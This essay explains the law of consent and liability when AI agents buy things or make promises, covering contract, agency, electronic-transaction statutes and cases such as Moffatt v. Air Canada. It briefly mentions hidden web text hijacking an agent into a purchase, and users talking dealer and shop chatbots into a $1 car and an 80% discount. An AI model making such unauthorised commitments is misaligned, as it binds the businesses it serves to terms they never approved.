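# How an AI Agent Should Obtain and Record Valid Consent Before Binding Actions

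## What makes consent valid, and who is bound when software acts

Consent is a person's agreement to take on an obligation, to give up a right, or to allow something that would otherwise wrong them. Most of the detailed law on consent comes from contract law, which developed around bargains, and the doctrine of informed consent, which developed mainly around medical treatment. Both assume that people speak for themselves or through another person. AI agents, which are programs that use language models to plan and carry out tasks with little supervision, now buy goods, open subscriptions and accept terms for their users. They also answer customers for the businesses that deploy them.

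A *binding action* is an act that creates, changes or gives up a legal or financial obligation, such as a purchase, a subscription or a waiver. The *principal* is the person or company for whom an agent acts and who is responsible for what the agent does within its authority. A *user's agent* acts for the person who takes on the obligation, and a *company's agent* deals with customers on the company's behalf.

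Suppose a traveller types "book me a flight under $500". Her agent finds a seat at $480, fills in her name and stored card, ticks the box accepting the airline's conditions, and buys a nonrefundable ticket. The flight leaves in three days, so she can't use the US rule that lets passengers cancel within 24 hours of booking, which covers only flights at least a week away. The next morning her meeting moves and she wants her money back. Whether she owes the $480 under contract law is separate from whether she consented to a nonrefundable ticket, so she may well owe the money even if she never gave that consent.

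### Offer, acceptance and the objective test

A contract forms when one side makes an offer, the other accepts it, and each gives something in exchange. On an airline's website, the listed fare is usually an invitation to buy. The customer's order is the offer and the airline's confirmation is the acceptance, though the site's terms can reverse these roles. In either case, the agent sent the customer's offer or acceptance, and the traveller saw none of the exchange.

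*Assent* means words or conduct that a reasonable person would take as agreement to a contract's terms. A private reservation has no effect if the other side has no way to know about it. American law students learn this from *Lucy v. Zehmer* (1954), in which a Virginia farmer signed a note on the back of a restaurant bill selling his farm for $50,000 and later insisted that he had been joking over drinks. The court enforced the sale because the buyer had good reason to take him seriously.

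On the web, this test doesn't require a person to read the terms. In *Wilkins v. Cruise*, a California appeals court sent a dispute to arbitration in July 2026 under terms linked in an app. LCW's *California Court Enforces Online Arbitration Agreement*, which discusses the case, advises the law firm's clients that clear notice beside a "continue" button can bind someone who read nothing.

But a click proves little without fair notice. Proskauer's *Online Contract Formation Turns on Design and Context* (2026) compares two federal appeals rulings from that year. In *Tejon v. Zeus Networks*, a divided court released a consumer because the link to the terms was not conspicuous enough, while in *Dahdah v. Rocket Mortgage*, another court held a consumer to an arbitration clause. Wording also matters. ArentFox Schiff's *No Assent, No Agreement* (2025) describes a screen in *Chabolla v. ClassPass*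 that paired the sentence "I agree to the Terms of Use and Privacy Policy" with a button marked "Redeem now". The judges found that the sign-up screens did not make the legal significance of the user's action clear. According to NCLC's consumer-law guide *Challenging Electronic Assent*, whoever wants to enforce the agreement bears the burden of proof. The guide also cites a Massachusetts court's remark that clicking lacks the "solemnity" of signing a document.

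Judges developed these rules for human readers. A program that reads a page's underlying text takes in a pale grey link as easily as a headline, so a court can learn very little from font and colour about what the program registered, and nothing about what its user knew. Mondaq's *Contracting by Agent* treats the problem as a set of ordinary contract questions: who presented the terms and to whom, which act counts as acceptance, and whether the agent stayed within what its principal had delegated. For the flight, the airline presented its terms to software, ticking the box was the acceptance, and the delegation was a single sentence that mentioned only a price.

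### Authority and ratification

The law already has well-developed rules for people who contract through others, as the traveller would have done if she had sent a human assistant. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006) summarizes common-law rules that US courts often follow. Agency arises under these rules when a principal agrees that someone will act on her behalf and under her control, and that person agrees to do so.

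The assistant has *actual authority* if, when she acts, she reasonably believes from what the principal has conveyed to her that the principal wants the thing done. This authority can be express or implied. The $500 limit is express, so she would have no actual authority to buy a $620 ticket. Nobody mentioned refunds, so the dispute would depend on what a sensible assistant would infer. Cheap fares are commonly nonrefundable, and an assistant who bought one would probably be within her authority. Her case would be weaker if she knew that the meeting was tentative.

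The airline might still hold the traveller to the $620 ticket through *apparent authority*, which some legal systems call ostensible authority. According to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), the principal's own words or conduct must have represented to the third party that the agent had authority, and the third party must have reasonably relied on that. An assistant cannot create apparent authority just by claiming to have permission. But a traveller who has given it her airline login and card, and has paid for earlier bookings without complaint, has given the airline a reason to think the assistant may book for her. The same paper notes that principals who want to avoid being bound typically argue that no agency existed or that the agent exceeded its limits. The second argument is weak against an airline that never saw the limit.

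*Ratification* occurs when a principal adopts an unauthorised act, which makes it binding as though she had authorised it from the start. She can ratify by conduct, so choosing a seat on the $620 flight would probably be enough. But she has to know the material facts first, and the airline's case is much weaker if she picked the seat before learning that the fare was nonrefundable. Ratification can therefore cure the lack of authority when an agent buys first and reports afterwards. However, a user who stays quiet after a notice reading "your flight is booked" has not clearly ratified the purchase, and she was not asked while she could still refuse.

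### Why the agent is a tool

The definition of agency does not fit when software takes the assistant's place, because an agent must agree to the principal's control and, as *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) points out, software does not agree to anything. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025) adds that agency law relies on penalties to discipline agents, and penalties do not work on a program. The test for actual authority is also hard to apply to software, since it depends on what the agent "reasonably believes". Treating the program as a legal person would not help the airline, because its contract would then be with a party that owns nothing and cannot pay damages.

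Lawyers have therefore mostly settled on treating an AI agent as an instrument of whoever uses it. Cripps, an English law firm, reasons in *Artificial Acceptance* that an AI system has no legal identity, so a user who sets it a task that requires accepting terms will be bound by the terms it accepts, including any the user never saw. *Putting GenAI on Notice* (2025) reaches the same conclusion for businesses and adds that treating bots as legal agents would change little, because their deployers would still be bound as principals.

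That last paper treats bots as tools because they do only what their deployers program them to do. This premise is outdated because neither the developer nor the user of a language model can fully predict its output. The conclusion can stand on other grounds: the traveller chose to use the agent, she gets the seat, and she could have set tighter limits, while the airline had no control over her instructions. Those grounds are strong for a $480 ticket but weaker for more unusual purchases.

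The tool theory can also be harsher on users than agency law. A principal can defend herself by showing that her human assistant overstepped and that the airline had no reason to believe the assistant was authorized. Someone who uses a tool has no such defense, because a tool has no authority to exceed, so she has to rely on the law of mistake or on a special rule for unexpected acts. That may be why *Governing AI Agents* (2025) uses agency law to diagnose the problems (agents know things their principals do not, they exercise discretion, and their loyalty is uncertain) while showing that the conventional solutions have limits when the agent is an AI. The tool theory applies equally to a company's agent, and in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) a Canadian tribunal held the airline responsible for what its chatbot had told a customer.

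### The American statutes on electronic agents

US legislators dealt with contracts between machines long before language models existed. The National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws' *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (1999)*, or UETA, is a model statute that takes effect in a state when that state enacts it. According to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*, the District of Columbia and every state except New York have done so. The Massachusetts General Court's *Automated transactions; contracts* follows section 14 of UETA almost word for word.

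An "electronic agent" under UETA is a computer program or other automated means that someone uses to start an action or respond to electronic records without review by an individual. Section 14 has three rules for it:

1. The electronic agents of two parties can form a contract by interacting, even if no individual knew of their actions or reviewed the resulting terms.
2. An electronic agent and an individual can form a contract, including where the individual does something that she is free to refuse and has reason to know will complete the deal.
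3. The ordinary law that applies to the contract determines its terms.

The first rule covers the flight, since the airline's booking system is also an electronic agent. A contract can still form even though the traveller never saw the conditions. The commissioners explained in their official comments that the human intention behind such a contract comes from the programming and use of the machine, and here the traveller used it by typing her instruction.

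Section 9 attributes an electronic record, such as the record of the purchase, to a person if it was that person's act. The comments count the acts of a person's electronic agent, "i.e., the tool", as the person's own, for example when a computer sends purchase orders because inventory data meet preset parameters. The legal effect of the record then depends on the context in which the person or the tool created it.

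The commissioners wrote that UETA is not a general contracting statute. Section 14 removes only the objection that no human took part, and leaves the rest of contract law unchanged. The traveller can still argue that the airline hid the refund term or that the contract rests on a mistake. A separate section lets an individual undo certain errors she makes when dealing with another party's machine. The Act covers only parties who have agreed to deal electronically, although a court can infer that agreement from the circumstances.

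The commissioners worked from the assumption that a machine would be confined to its preset programming. But they thought it conceivable that agents would one day act "autonomously, and not just automatically", and they expected courts to read the definition accordingly. This leaves judges room to adapt the Act to a language model, with almost no guidance on how to do it.

The federal E-SIGN Act of 2000, in the U.S. Code's *Electronic Signatures in Global and National Commerce*, covers transactions in interstate or foreign commerce, including New York's. Under its one-sentence rule on electronic agents, nobody may deny a contract legal effect solely because an electronic agent helped to form it, provided that the agent's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound". Congress did not define when an action is attributable. The $480 ticket is easy to attribute to the traveller.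 But if hidden text on a travel site had hijacked her agent and made it buy a stranger's ticket, E-SIGN would leave the question to other law, and a lawyer could argue it either way.

### Two newer models

The UN's trade-law commission, UNCITRAL (2025), gives a fuller answer in its Model Law on Automated Contracting, adopted in July 2024. The model law has legal force only in states that enact it. It applies whether or not a system always gives the same output for the same input, so it covers language models. The drafters avoided the word "autonomous" because it could suggest that software has a will of its own.

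Under Article 7, if the parties have agreed on a procedure for attributing an automated system's actions, that procedure governs. Otherwise, the action is attributed to the person who uses the system for that purpose. The official guide lists factors that can identify that person: who deployed the system, who controlled its operating parameters, who benefited, the type of contract, and what is customary in the trade or between the parties. Most of these factors point to the traveller, and the company that hosts her agent does not become the buyer merely by running the software. An unexpected outcome alone is not a reason to refuse attribution.

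A state can soften this by enacting the optional article 8. It stops the other party from relying on an automated action if the party to whom the law attributes the action could not reasonably have expected it, and the other party knew, or could reasonably be expected to have known, that it was not expected. If an agent bought forty seats in one name on the same flight, the purchase might well meet both conditions. The nonrefundable ticket probably meets neither, because such fares are common and the airline had no sign that this passenger would object.

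UNCITRAL drafted its model law for commerce in general, and it does not override consumer-protection rules. The European Law Institute's *ELI Publishes Guiding Principles and Model Rules on Digital Assistants* (2025) presents 25 articles specifically for consumers, which the institute's fellows adopted in April 2025. These are also proposals and are not yet binding. In the European Law Institute's *ELI DACC Model Rules Webinar II* (2025), their co-reporter Marie Jull Sørensen explained that a consumer who shops through an assistant has two contracts, one with the assistant's supplier and one with the trader. Article 6 requires the supplier's product to let the consumer confirm a contract or object to it, or else to let her opt out entirely. Article 22 concerns the trader and limits attribution of the assistant's actions to the consumer when they depart from reasonable expectations.

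At that event, Sophia Tang of Wuhan University doubted that the institute had left agency theory behind, since its "tools" have agent-like features, and worried about fairness to traders when an assistant behaves unpredictably. Dirk Staudenmayer of the European Commission praised the legal certainty but thought some of the obligations were too rigid. Tang's concern about traders is the more serious. An airline that sold an ordinary ticket at an ordinary price did nothing wrong, and any rule that frees the traveller leaves someone else with the loss. The assistant's supplier could plausibly bear that loss because it designed the confirmation step, though heavy liability could keep small suppliers out of the market.

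Even the key phrase, "unexpected outcome", has no settled meaning. Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner (2026) offer three definitions in *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions*, a working draft for contracts between businesses. The first compares the action with parameters in the contract, the second with what the parties could reasonably expect, and the third with the parameters or objectives that the user set. If consumers had the same choice of definitions, the traveller would lose under the third, because the only parameter she set was the price. She would have a weak argument under the second.

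The law firm Freshfields, summarising an EU review of consumer law, reports a concern that automated contracting will produce more contracts that users did not consent to, and so more challenges to their validity. Some traders may respond by blocking automated tools from their sites or requiring the user's explicit consent.

### Informed consent

None of these rules depends on whether the traveller understood what she was buying. Informed consent starts from that question. Accounts of the doctrine usually break it into five elements, and each of them carries over to the flight:

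- **Disclosure:** someone tells her the price, the times and the lack of a refund.
- **Understanding:** she grasps that cancelling means losing $480.
- **Voluntariness:** nobody coerces or manipulates her, for instance with a false countdown.
- **Capacity:** she is able to make the decision, as a young child using a parent's account would not be.
- **Authorisation:** she actually says yes to this purchase, which is more than failing to object.

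Nobody can be told everything, so courts have limited the duty to disclose to material information. In *Canterbury v. Spence* (1972), a surgeon had not told a 19-year-old patient that a back operation carried roughly a one per cent risk of paralysis. The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., based the duty on what the patient needed to know, rather than on what doctors customarily disclosed, which was the test many courts used at the time. It held that a risk is material when a reasonable person, in what the doctor knows or should know to be the patient's position, would be likely to consider it significant in deciding on the treatment.

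The UK Supreme Court took a similar approach in *Montgomery v. Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015) and added to it. Nadine Montgomery was small and had diabetes, which meant a nine to ten per cent risk that her baby's shoulders would get stuck during a vaginal birth. Her obstetrician did not mention this, partly because she thought most women told of the risk would ask for a caesarean. Montgomery's son was born with severe disabilities. If a doctor withholds a fact because it would change the patient's mind, the doctor has more or less conceded that the fact is material. The court required doctors to disclose material risks and reasonable alternatives. It held that a risk is material if a reasonable person in the patient's position would be likely to attach significance to it, or if the doctor knows or should know that this particular patient would.

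The test also works for purchases, where *material information* means the facts that a reasonable person in the user's position would want before deciding. A no-refund term on a fare clearly qualifies. *Montgomery*'s second limb demands more of a user's agent than of a doctor, because the agent may have read the user's calendar and email. If a message in her inbox warned that the meeting might move, an agent with access to it had good reason to treat the refund term as important to this traveller.

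### Which standard an agent should meet

Someone can enter a contract with a click without giving informed consent to all its terms, because a contract depends on what the other side could reasonably believe, while informed consent depends on what the person herself understood. The airline received a completed order and a ticked box, which is very probably enough for a contract. But the traveller knew nothing about the refund term, so she did not give informed consent to it.

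The contrast is a little less sharp in practice. Contract law also protects children and victims of fraud or duress, and judges in medical cases mostly examine what the doctor did. The *Canterbury* court accepted that a doctor who makes a reasonable effort to explain has done his duty even if the patient does not fully understand. *Montgomery* is stricter about the quality of that effort, and rules out "bombarding the patient with technical information" or routinely demanding a signature. *A History and Theory of Informed Consent* (1986), by Ruth Faden and Tom Beauchamp, draws the underlying distinction between a person's real, autonomous authorisation and consent that merely satisfies an institution's rules, such as a ticked box.

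A user's agent should aim for the first kind. The objective test exists to protect the airline, which must rely on what it can see. The agent works for the traveller, and it does its job badly if it leaves her with an enforceable contract she would have refused. None of the American or UN texts imposes this duty on the agent. The European Law Institute's article 6 comes closest, but a confirmation button alone would not guarantee that anyone understood what it confirmed. For now, the higher standard is mainly a design goal. A company's agent also has a plainer reason to adopt it, because customers who understood the terms have little ground to contest them later.

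People delegate errands to avoid thinking about them, so an agent that explained the terms of every small purchase would be worse than no agent. Whether a question is worth asking depends on how much it could save and how often. Suppose the traveller values her time at $30 an hour and a question takes her 20 seconds, or about 17 cents' worth of time. If the question might save her the whole price of a $480 ticket, it is worth asking if it does so at least once in about 2,900 times. For a $4 pack of batteries, it would have to do so about once in 24 times, and it probably won't. These figures also leave out the tendency of people who face many requests to approve them without reading.

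The objection is right about batteries, and the doctrine can accommodate much of it. Few facts about a $4 purchase are material. A person may also decline information. The *Montgomery* court accepted that a patient can choose not to hear about the risks, and if a traveller tells her agent never to ask about refunds on fares below $500, the agent should respect that choice. A traveller who says only "book me a flight under $500" has set a price limit but has not declined to hear about refunds. The agent could have settled the refund term with one short question: "The fare is $480 with no refund if you cancel, and a refundable seat costs $560. Which do you want?"

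## When a company is bound by what its chatbot or software does

The traveller's agent accepted a refund term that she never saw, but a company's agent can also offer a customer terms that the company never approved. When the customer asks the company to honour them, the company usually denies that the words were its own or argues that the customer should have known better. Courts and tribunals in several countries have ruled on both arguments, mostly in small cases.

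### Moffatt v. Air Canada

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on November 11, 2022. That day Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver and asked its support chatbot about bereavement fares, reduced prices for people travelling after a death in the immediate family. The Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) quotes part of the answer, in which the chatbot said that customers who had "already travelled" could still claim the reduced rate by filling in a form "within 90 days of the date your ticket was issued".

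The words "bereavement fares" in that answer linked to another page of the site, where the airline had written that the policy did not cover requests made after travel was complete. Moffatt bought a one-way ticket that day for $794.98 (all sums are in Canadian dollars) and a ticket home five days later for $845.38, then applied for the reduced rate on November 17. Air Canada refused. A representative admitted by email that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but pointed to the link.

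Moffatt took the claim, without a lawyer, to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. Christopher Rivers, the tribunal member who decided it, treated it as a claim for *negligent misrepresentation*. This is a tort, meaning a civil wrong that does not depend on a contract, and it makes people pay for losses that their careless false statements cause. Moffatt had to prove five elements, and Rivers found all of them:

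1. Air Canada owed Moffatt a duty of care, because it was a service provider dealing with a consumer.
2. The statement was inaccurate or misleading, as the airline's own webpage showed.
3. Air Canada was negligent, because it had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate.
4. Moffatt reasonably relied on the answer, having no reason to know that one part of the website was right and another wrong.
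5. The reliance caused a loss, because Moffatt would not have flown at the last minute for the full fare.

Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Rivers took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called the argument "a remarkable submission". He held that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and the airline was responsible for everything on the site.

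The airline's point about the link was stronger, because the chatbot's wrong answer linked to the correct information. Rivers replied that Air Canada had not explained why customers should check one part of its website against another. The chatbot had also given Moffatt a deadline and a form, which is all most people would want to know before booking.

Much of the case depended on who had kept evidence. Moffatt had a screenshot of the chatbot's answer and had emailed it to the airline. Air Canada relied on its tariff, the document that contains an airline's conditions of carriage, but described the relevant terms without filing them. Rivers therefore held that the airline had not proved a contractual defence. Air Canada also gave him no information about how the chatbot worked. *From Control Boundary to Insurance Claim* (2026), a paper on insuring losses caused by AI, notes that the public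 decision shows no prompt, model or policy-version records from the airline.

Air Canada's missing evidence also determined the damages, which aim to put the claimant where they would have been without the misrepresentation. Moffatt testified that an Air Canada employee had quoted a bereavement fare of about $380 each way by phone. The airline denied everything in general terms but offered no other figure. Rivers therefore drew an adverse inference, assuming that the missing evidence would not have helped the airline, and accepted $380. He then added taxes and charges, which Moffatt had left out, and concluded that the two flights should have cost $979.48. He found that Moffatt had paid $1,630.36, so the damages were $650.88. Interest of $36.14 and $125 in tribunal fees brought the order to $812.02.

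The tribunal made two arithmetic errors, both in the airline's favour. The two ticket prices add up to $1,640.36, but the tribunal's total was $10 lower. The reduced cost of the outbound flight ($380, plus $62.12 in charges and $22.11 in tax) is $464.23, but the tribunal wrote $474.23. With the correct arithmetic, Moffatt should have received another $20.

### The limits of the ruling

Moffatt won by showing reliance on what the chatbot said, and Rivers did not find that the chatbot had made a contract. The award looks like enforcement of a promise because Rivers measured the loss against the bereavement fare. This tort would not have helped a passenger who bought a full-fare ticket before asking the chatbot, because that passenger would have lost nothing by believing it.

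The ruling also has little weight as precedent. The tribunal hears small claims of up to $5,000, as McKeen (2024) notes in *It Was My Chatbot, Not Me*. Its decisions do not bind the courts. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149* (2024), an email to a mailing list of private-law scholars, Steve Hedley called it a "low-level decision" whose problem was "only rather superficially analyzed". A likely reason is the absence of lawyers. In the same discussion, Daly (2024) observed in *Re: Moffatt v. Air Canada* that an employee had represented the airline and that the tribunal generally excludes lawyers. Kelvin Low, another member of the list, thought the central holding must be right whatever technology a company uses to make its statements.

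Barry Sookman, a Canadian technology lawyer, agrees that companies are generally responsible for their computer systems, but regrets that the tribunal said so little about why Air Canada was negligent. The airline could have described how it trained and tested the chatbot and argued that it had taken reasonable care despite the wrong answer. It also does not seem to have relied on any disclaimer in its website terms. Sookman later added, citing an article in the Canadian Bar Association's magazine, that Air Canada had not used AI to build the chatbot, so the best-known ruling on AI chatbots may concern a conventional program.

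His point about testing is the most serious of these criticisms. Rivers inferred carelessness almost directly from a wrong answer, which is reasonable when a company offers no explanation. But even a thoroughly tested language model could occasionally give a false answer. A court would then have to decide whether reasonable care in building the system is enough, or whether the company must also check answers that customers are likely to act on.

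### Whose knowledge counts when programs trade

Under the tool theory, a chatbot can also form a contract. McDermott's *Can Chatbot Interactions Lead To Enforceable Contracts* (2024) adds that customers must reasonably understand the chatbot to be the company's authorised instrument. The law firm borrows an example from the *Restatement of Agency* about a dog that fetches beer. The dog's owner still has to pay if the dog starts making trips that nobody ordered.

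A company that regrets such a contract will probably plead mistake, which raises the question of what a program's owner can be said to know. The leading decision is the Singapore Court of Appeal's *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020). Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange, and B2C2 traded on it with software. Quoine's own program made about 98% of the market-making trades, which ensure that there is usually someone to buy from or sell to. In April 2017 Quoine failed to make necessary changes to several critical systems, and the exchange ran short of orders.

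B2C2's program needed a starting price to run, so its designer, Maxime Boonen, had given it a fallback price of 10 bitcoin for one ether, about 250 times the market rate of 0.04. The exchange's software calculated from the nearly empty order book that two customers trading with borrowed ether might be unable to repay it. It automatically bought ether for them at the best price available, which was B2C2's fallback. In 13 trades, B2C2 received about 3,092 bitcoin for ether worth roughly 12 bitcoin.

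Quoine cancelled the trades the next day, although its own terms described a filled order as irreversible. B2C2 sued for breach of contract, and Quoine argued that its two customers had traded by mistake. Under the doctrine of *unilateral mistake*, a contract is void if one side was wrong about a fundamental term and the other side knew it. Singapore's courts may also set a contract aside if the other side didn't know but should have, and behaved unconscionably.

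The majority held that the customers were mistaken about the circumstances, not about a term. Their orders were to buy at the best available price, and they did, but they had wrongly assumed that the exchange would not break down. The majority then considered what B2C2 had known, in case this kind of mistake could count. No human at B2C2 knew about the trades as they happened, so the judges looked at the programmer's state of mind. They asked whether Boonen knew or should have known that only a mistaken party would ever accept the fallback price, and whether he had set out to exploit such a mistake. He had chosen the price mainly to keep the program running and to protect B2C2 if something unexpected happened, so Quoine lost.

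The judges also took into account anything that the programmer, or whoever was running the program, learned before the contract formed. Otherwise a trader could discover that its software was profiting from other people's errors and leave it on. Jonathan Mance dissented. *Algorithmic Contracts* explains that he would have allowed a court to set aside a contract if the mistake would be obvious to a reasonable person.

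The majority stressed that B2C2's program was deterministic, always giving the same output for the same input. It therefore made sense to ask why Boonen had programmed that output. Nobody chooses a language model's individual answers, so Mance's approach is easier to apply to them. The majority's rule about later knowledge still works, though. Suppose a shop's agent quotes the price of a single tile, customers think it is the price of a box, and the staff learn this from complaints. If the shop leaves the agent running, it can hardly claim ignorance when the next customer makes the same mistake.

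### Rulings since Moffatt

The most detailed judgment so far on a company's AI chatbot comes from Germany and concerns Aesthetify, a cosmetic treatment company run by two doctors known as Dr. Rick and Dr. Nick. In April 2025 someone asked the chatbot on its website whether the two were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery. The chatbot said yes and offered an appointment, although neither doctor had completed any specialist training. In reply to two more questions, it called them specialists in "aesthetic medicine" and "aesthetic treatments", which are not recognised specialist titles in Germany.

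The consumer association Verbraucherzentrale NRW sued under Germany's unfair-competition law and has published the judgment, which the Higher Regional Court of Hamm gave in May 2026. Aesthetify had four main defences, and the court rejected them all:

- The chatbot worked autonomously. The court saw it as a technical means of communicating with customers, over which the company had enough control. After the complaint, the company had stopped the false answers with an added instruction and a keyword filter.
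- Nobody could trace how it produced a particular answer. The court held that the decision to put the chatbot on the website was the company's own, and compared the case with an earlier one about software that generated contracts without human involvement.
- A contractor had trained it only on accurate material. The court replied that patients were bound to ask about qualifications, so the company should have foreseen false answers on the subject and prevented them before launch.
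- Everyone knows that AI makes mistakes. The court found no such general experience and thought that many consumers trust a computer's answer *more*, because they regard machines as less error-prone than people.

The court did not decide whether a company is responsible for false answers that a user provokes with leading questions, because the questions in this case were neutral. It prohibited the false claims, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each breach, and ordered Aesthetify to pay €260 for the association's warning letter. This kind of injunction does not require an injured customer or a contract. According to CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V. v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026), the ruling was not yet final in June 2026 because the court had allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice.

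A Chinese court reached a different result in December 2025, in a case about a different kind of chatbot, a general-purpose AI app. A man named Liang was using it to research universities when it gave him false information about a campus. When he objected, the app still described the information as correct. *AI Chatbot Promised User US$14,000, Court Says It Doesn't Have to Pay* (Li, 2026) quotes the app's offer to pay him 100,000 yuan if it was wrong and its advice to sue in the Hangzhou Internet Court. He sued there for 9,999 yuan and lost.

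Lawyers at King & Wood Mallesons explain the court's reasoning in CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable* (2026). The court held that an AI system cannot make a declaration of intent, that nothing showed the provider had used the app to express an intention to pay compensation, and that Liang could not reasonably rely on the promise. It also found that the provider was not at fault, because it had displayed conspicuous warnings and used standard methods to improve accuracy. The ruling conflicts less with *Moffatt* and the German ruling than it first seems to, because Liang asked a general-purpose app about other organisations, whereas Moffatt asked an airline about its own refunds. A company that deploys a chatbot to explain its own terms gives customers a much better reason to rely on the answers.

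DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) found no US decision similar to *Moffatt* as of June. In December 2024, a judge considered a related claim in *Smith v. Substack*, which The Volokh Conspiracy's *Can You Sue Over Assurances Made by Company's Customer Service AI Chatbot?* (2024) quotes at length. Smith complained that the publishing platform had ignored him after its chatbot told him, "Yes, we respond to all complaints." He relied on *promissory estoppel*, a doctrine that can enforce a promise without a bargain if someone relied on it to their detriment. The judge dismissed the claim because the chatbot had not said how or when Substack would respond, and because Smith had not shown that he spent substantial effort or money in reliance on the promise. Neither reason depends on the promise coming from a chatbot, so a claim could well succeed if a chatbot made a definite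 promise and relying on it cost the customer money.

A California statute, AB 316, which DLA Piper also describes, bars a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". The defendant can still dispute causation, foreseeability and the other side's share of the fault. DLA Piper thinks courts may be moving towards strict liability, meaning liability without proof of fault, for what companies' chatbots say. However, two rulings are weak evidence of a trend, and *Moffatt* at least formally required negligence.

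Customers still have to prove their losses. In March 2026 the Dutch financial complaints body Kifid (2026) considered a woman's claim that wrong and incomplete chatbot advice and poor help from the bank Bunq had kept her from her savings for over two months. Kifid upheld part of her complaint, which also concerned a data-protection request, but awarded her no damages.

### Episodes that no court ruled on

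Some of the best-known chatbot promises never went to court. Gilbert + Tobin, an Australian law firm, recounts how a user persuaded a General Motors dealer's chatbot to accept $1 for a new car and to call the deal legally binding. The firm also describes a theory that anyone who sets up an AI program to make contracts is making an open offer to deal on whatever terms the program proposes. Taken literally, this theory would require the dealer to sell the car for $1. Ordinary contract law probably would not, because the buyer knew the dealer had not meant to sell at that price.

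The same objection applies to a small British shop whose customer reportedly spent an hour talking its chatbot into an 80% discount. The checkout rejected the coupon code the chatbot produced, but the customer paid a deposit on an order worth thousands of pounds and put the code in the comments. The owner cancelled the order and returned the deposit. Hinojosa argues in *The Bot Gave Away the Store* that apparent authority should generally bind businesses in such cases because they present their chatbots as official customer service. That argument is persuasive when a customer asks a simple question and believes the answer, but someone who needs an hour to obtain a discount and then sees the checkout reject it has good reason to doubt that the shop agreed.

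Robert Brown of Utah had a much better claim, because he asked for a definite sum, his request was plausible, and he had no reason to suspect a mistake. KSL's *What is a company's obligation when AI chatbot makes a promise* reports that he asked his home-warranty company to pay him the $3,000 maximum instead of replacing his air conditioner, an option he said his contract allowed. The reply in the chat accepted his request, and Brown thought it came from a person. When no money came, an employee told him that the company had been using an AI for about a week and that it was "miscommunicating to people". The company eventually paid after a television reporter contacted it, so no court decided whether it had to.

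### Rules for a company's agent

No statute or ruling lays down a full set of rules for a company's agent, but these cases support some fairly specific ones.

**Promises.** The agent may explain existing terms but should not create a discount, refund, payout or waiver in conversation. If the company wants it to grant refunds, a separate system should check the customer's eligibility and the amount, and the agent should confirm the refund only after that system approves it. This would have stopped the British chatbot from giving out a code that the checkout didn't recognise. The agent should also avoid assurances such as "we respond to all complaints" unless they are true. Substack won partly because the promise was vague, but the agent still shouldn't make vague promises to customers.

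When an answer concerns price, refunds, deadlines, eligibility or professional qualifications, the agent should look up the current term and quote the relevant sentence. A link is not enough, as the Air Canada case showed. Moffatt needed to read something like this before paying: "You must apply for the bereavement fare before you travel. We can't refund the difference afterwards." The airline's webpage was less clear. It excluded requests made after travel was complete, and Moffatt applied the day before the flight home, so the return ticket arguably still qualified. If the agent cannot find the term, or finds two conflicting versions, it should say so rather than guess.

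The agent should transfer the conversation to a person when the customer asks for one, wants an exception or disputes an answer, when the sources conflict, and when the customer is about to spend a significant sum based on something the agent can't confirm. Two Dutch regulators say companies must always offer customers a real employee and make clear when they are using a chatbot, according to DutchNews' *Chatbots can't replace human customer service staff* (2025). One of them, the competition authority ACM (2026), planned to complete joint guidelines on the subject in autumn 2026. The employee needs to see the conversation so far. Moffatt spoke to an Air Canada representative on the day of the first booking, but nothing in evidence showed that they discussed applying after the flight. If the representative had seen the chatbot's answer, they could have corrected it at no cost.

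**Correcting mistakes.** Once staff know an answer is wrong, they should disable it that day and contact customers who may have acted on it. *Quoine* suggests that a court may consider what a company learned while its software was running. The company should also keep the exact answer and the policy then in force, so it does not have to rely on the customer's screenshot. If a customer relied on the answer in good faith and the sum is small, paying is often sensible. Sookman wondered in National Magazine's *Proving AI's misrepresentation* whether Air Canada would have done better to settle.

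**Disclaimers.** A notice that "AI can make mistakes" doesn't identify which answers are wrong. If the agent then gives a precise deadline and a form to fill in, most people will reasonably follow that answer. The Hamm court rejected the argument that users already know to check, and Hinojosa argues that standard disclaimers should not protect a business that uses its chatbot as an official service channel. The Hangzhou court gave weight to conspicuous warnings, but in a case about a general-purpose app. Air Canada apparently never raised a disclaimer, so *Moffatt* does not settle whether a prominent one could have made the customer's reliance unreasonable.

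Sending different terms in a later email may not help the company either. Afik & Co.'s *Legal Updates* (2026) describes a telecoms customer who agreed on a price by text message with a human sales representative, then received a summary that included extra charges. He did not reply to the summary, but the court still held the company to the text messages. A company whose chatbot has made a definite offer should expect the same argument. A warning is more likely to protect the company if it is specific and comes before the customer pays, for example: "I can't confirm that you qualify for this refund. Please don't book on the basis that you'll get it until a member of staff has checked."

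## Deciding which actions need fresh approval and which can be authorised in advance

A user whose agent spends her money has to decide which actions need her approval each time and which she can authorise in advance. *Fresh approval* is consent she gives to one specific action just before it happens, with its final details in front of her. *Standing permission* is consent she gives in advance to a class of actions within stated limits, such as "reorder coffee when it runs low, up to $20 a month".

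A user who must approve every purchase has delegated little more than the searching. If she instead gives standing permission, she never looks at a particular purchase and decides whether to make it. Most users will want to approve some actions individually and authorise others in advance, so the agent needs a way to tell which are which.

### Sorting actions

An agent can sort a proposed action with five questions, in this order:

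1. Does the instruction cover it? "Book me a flight under $500" covers a $480 seat but not travel insurance or an airline credit card. If the action falls outside the instruction, the agent should ask or leave it out. If the instruction is silent on a point that most people would care about, such as refunds, the agent should ask about that point.
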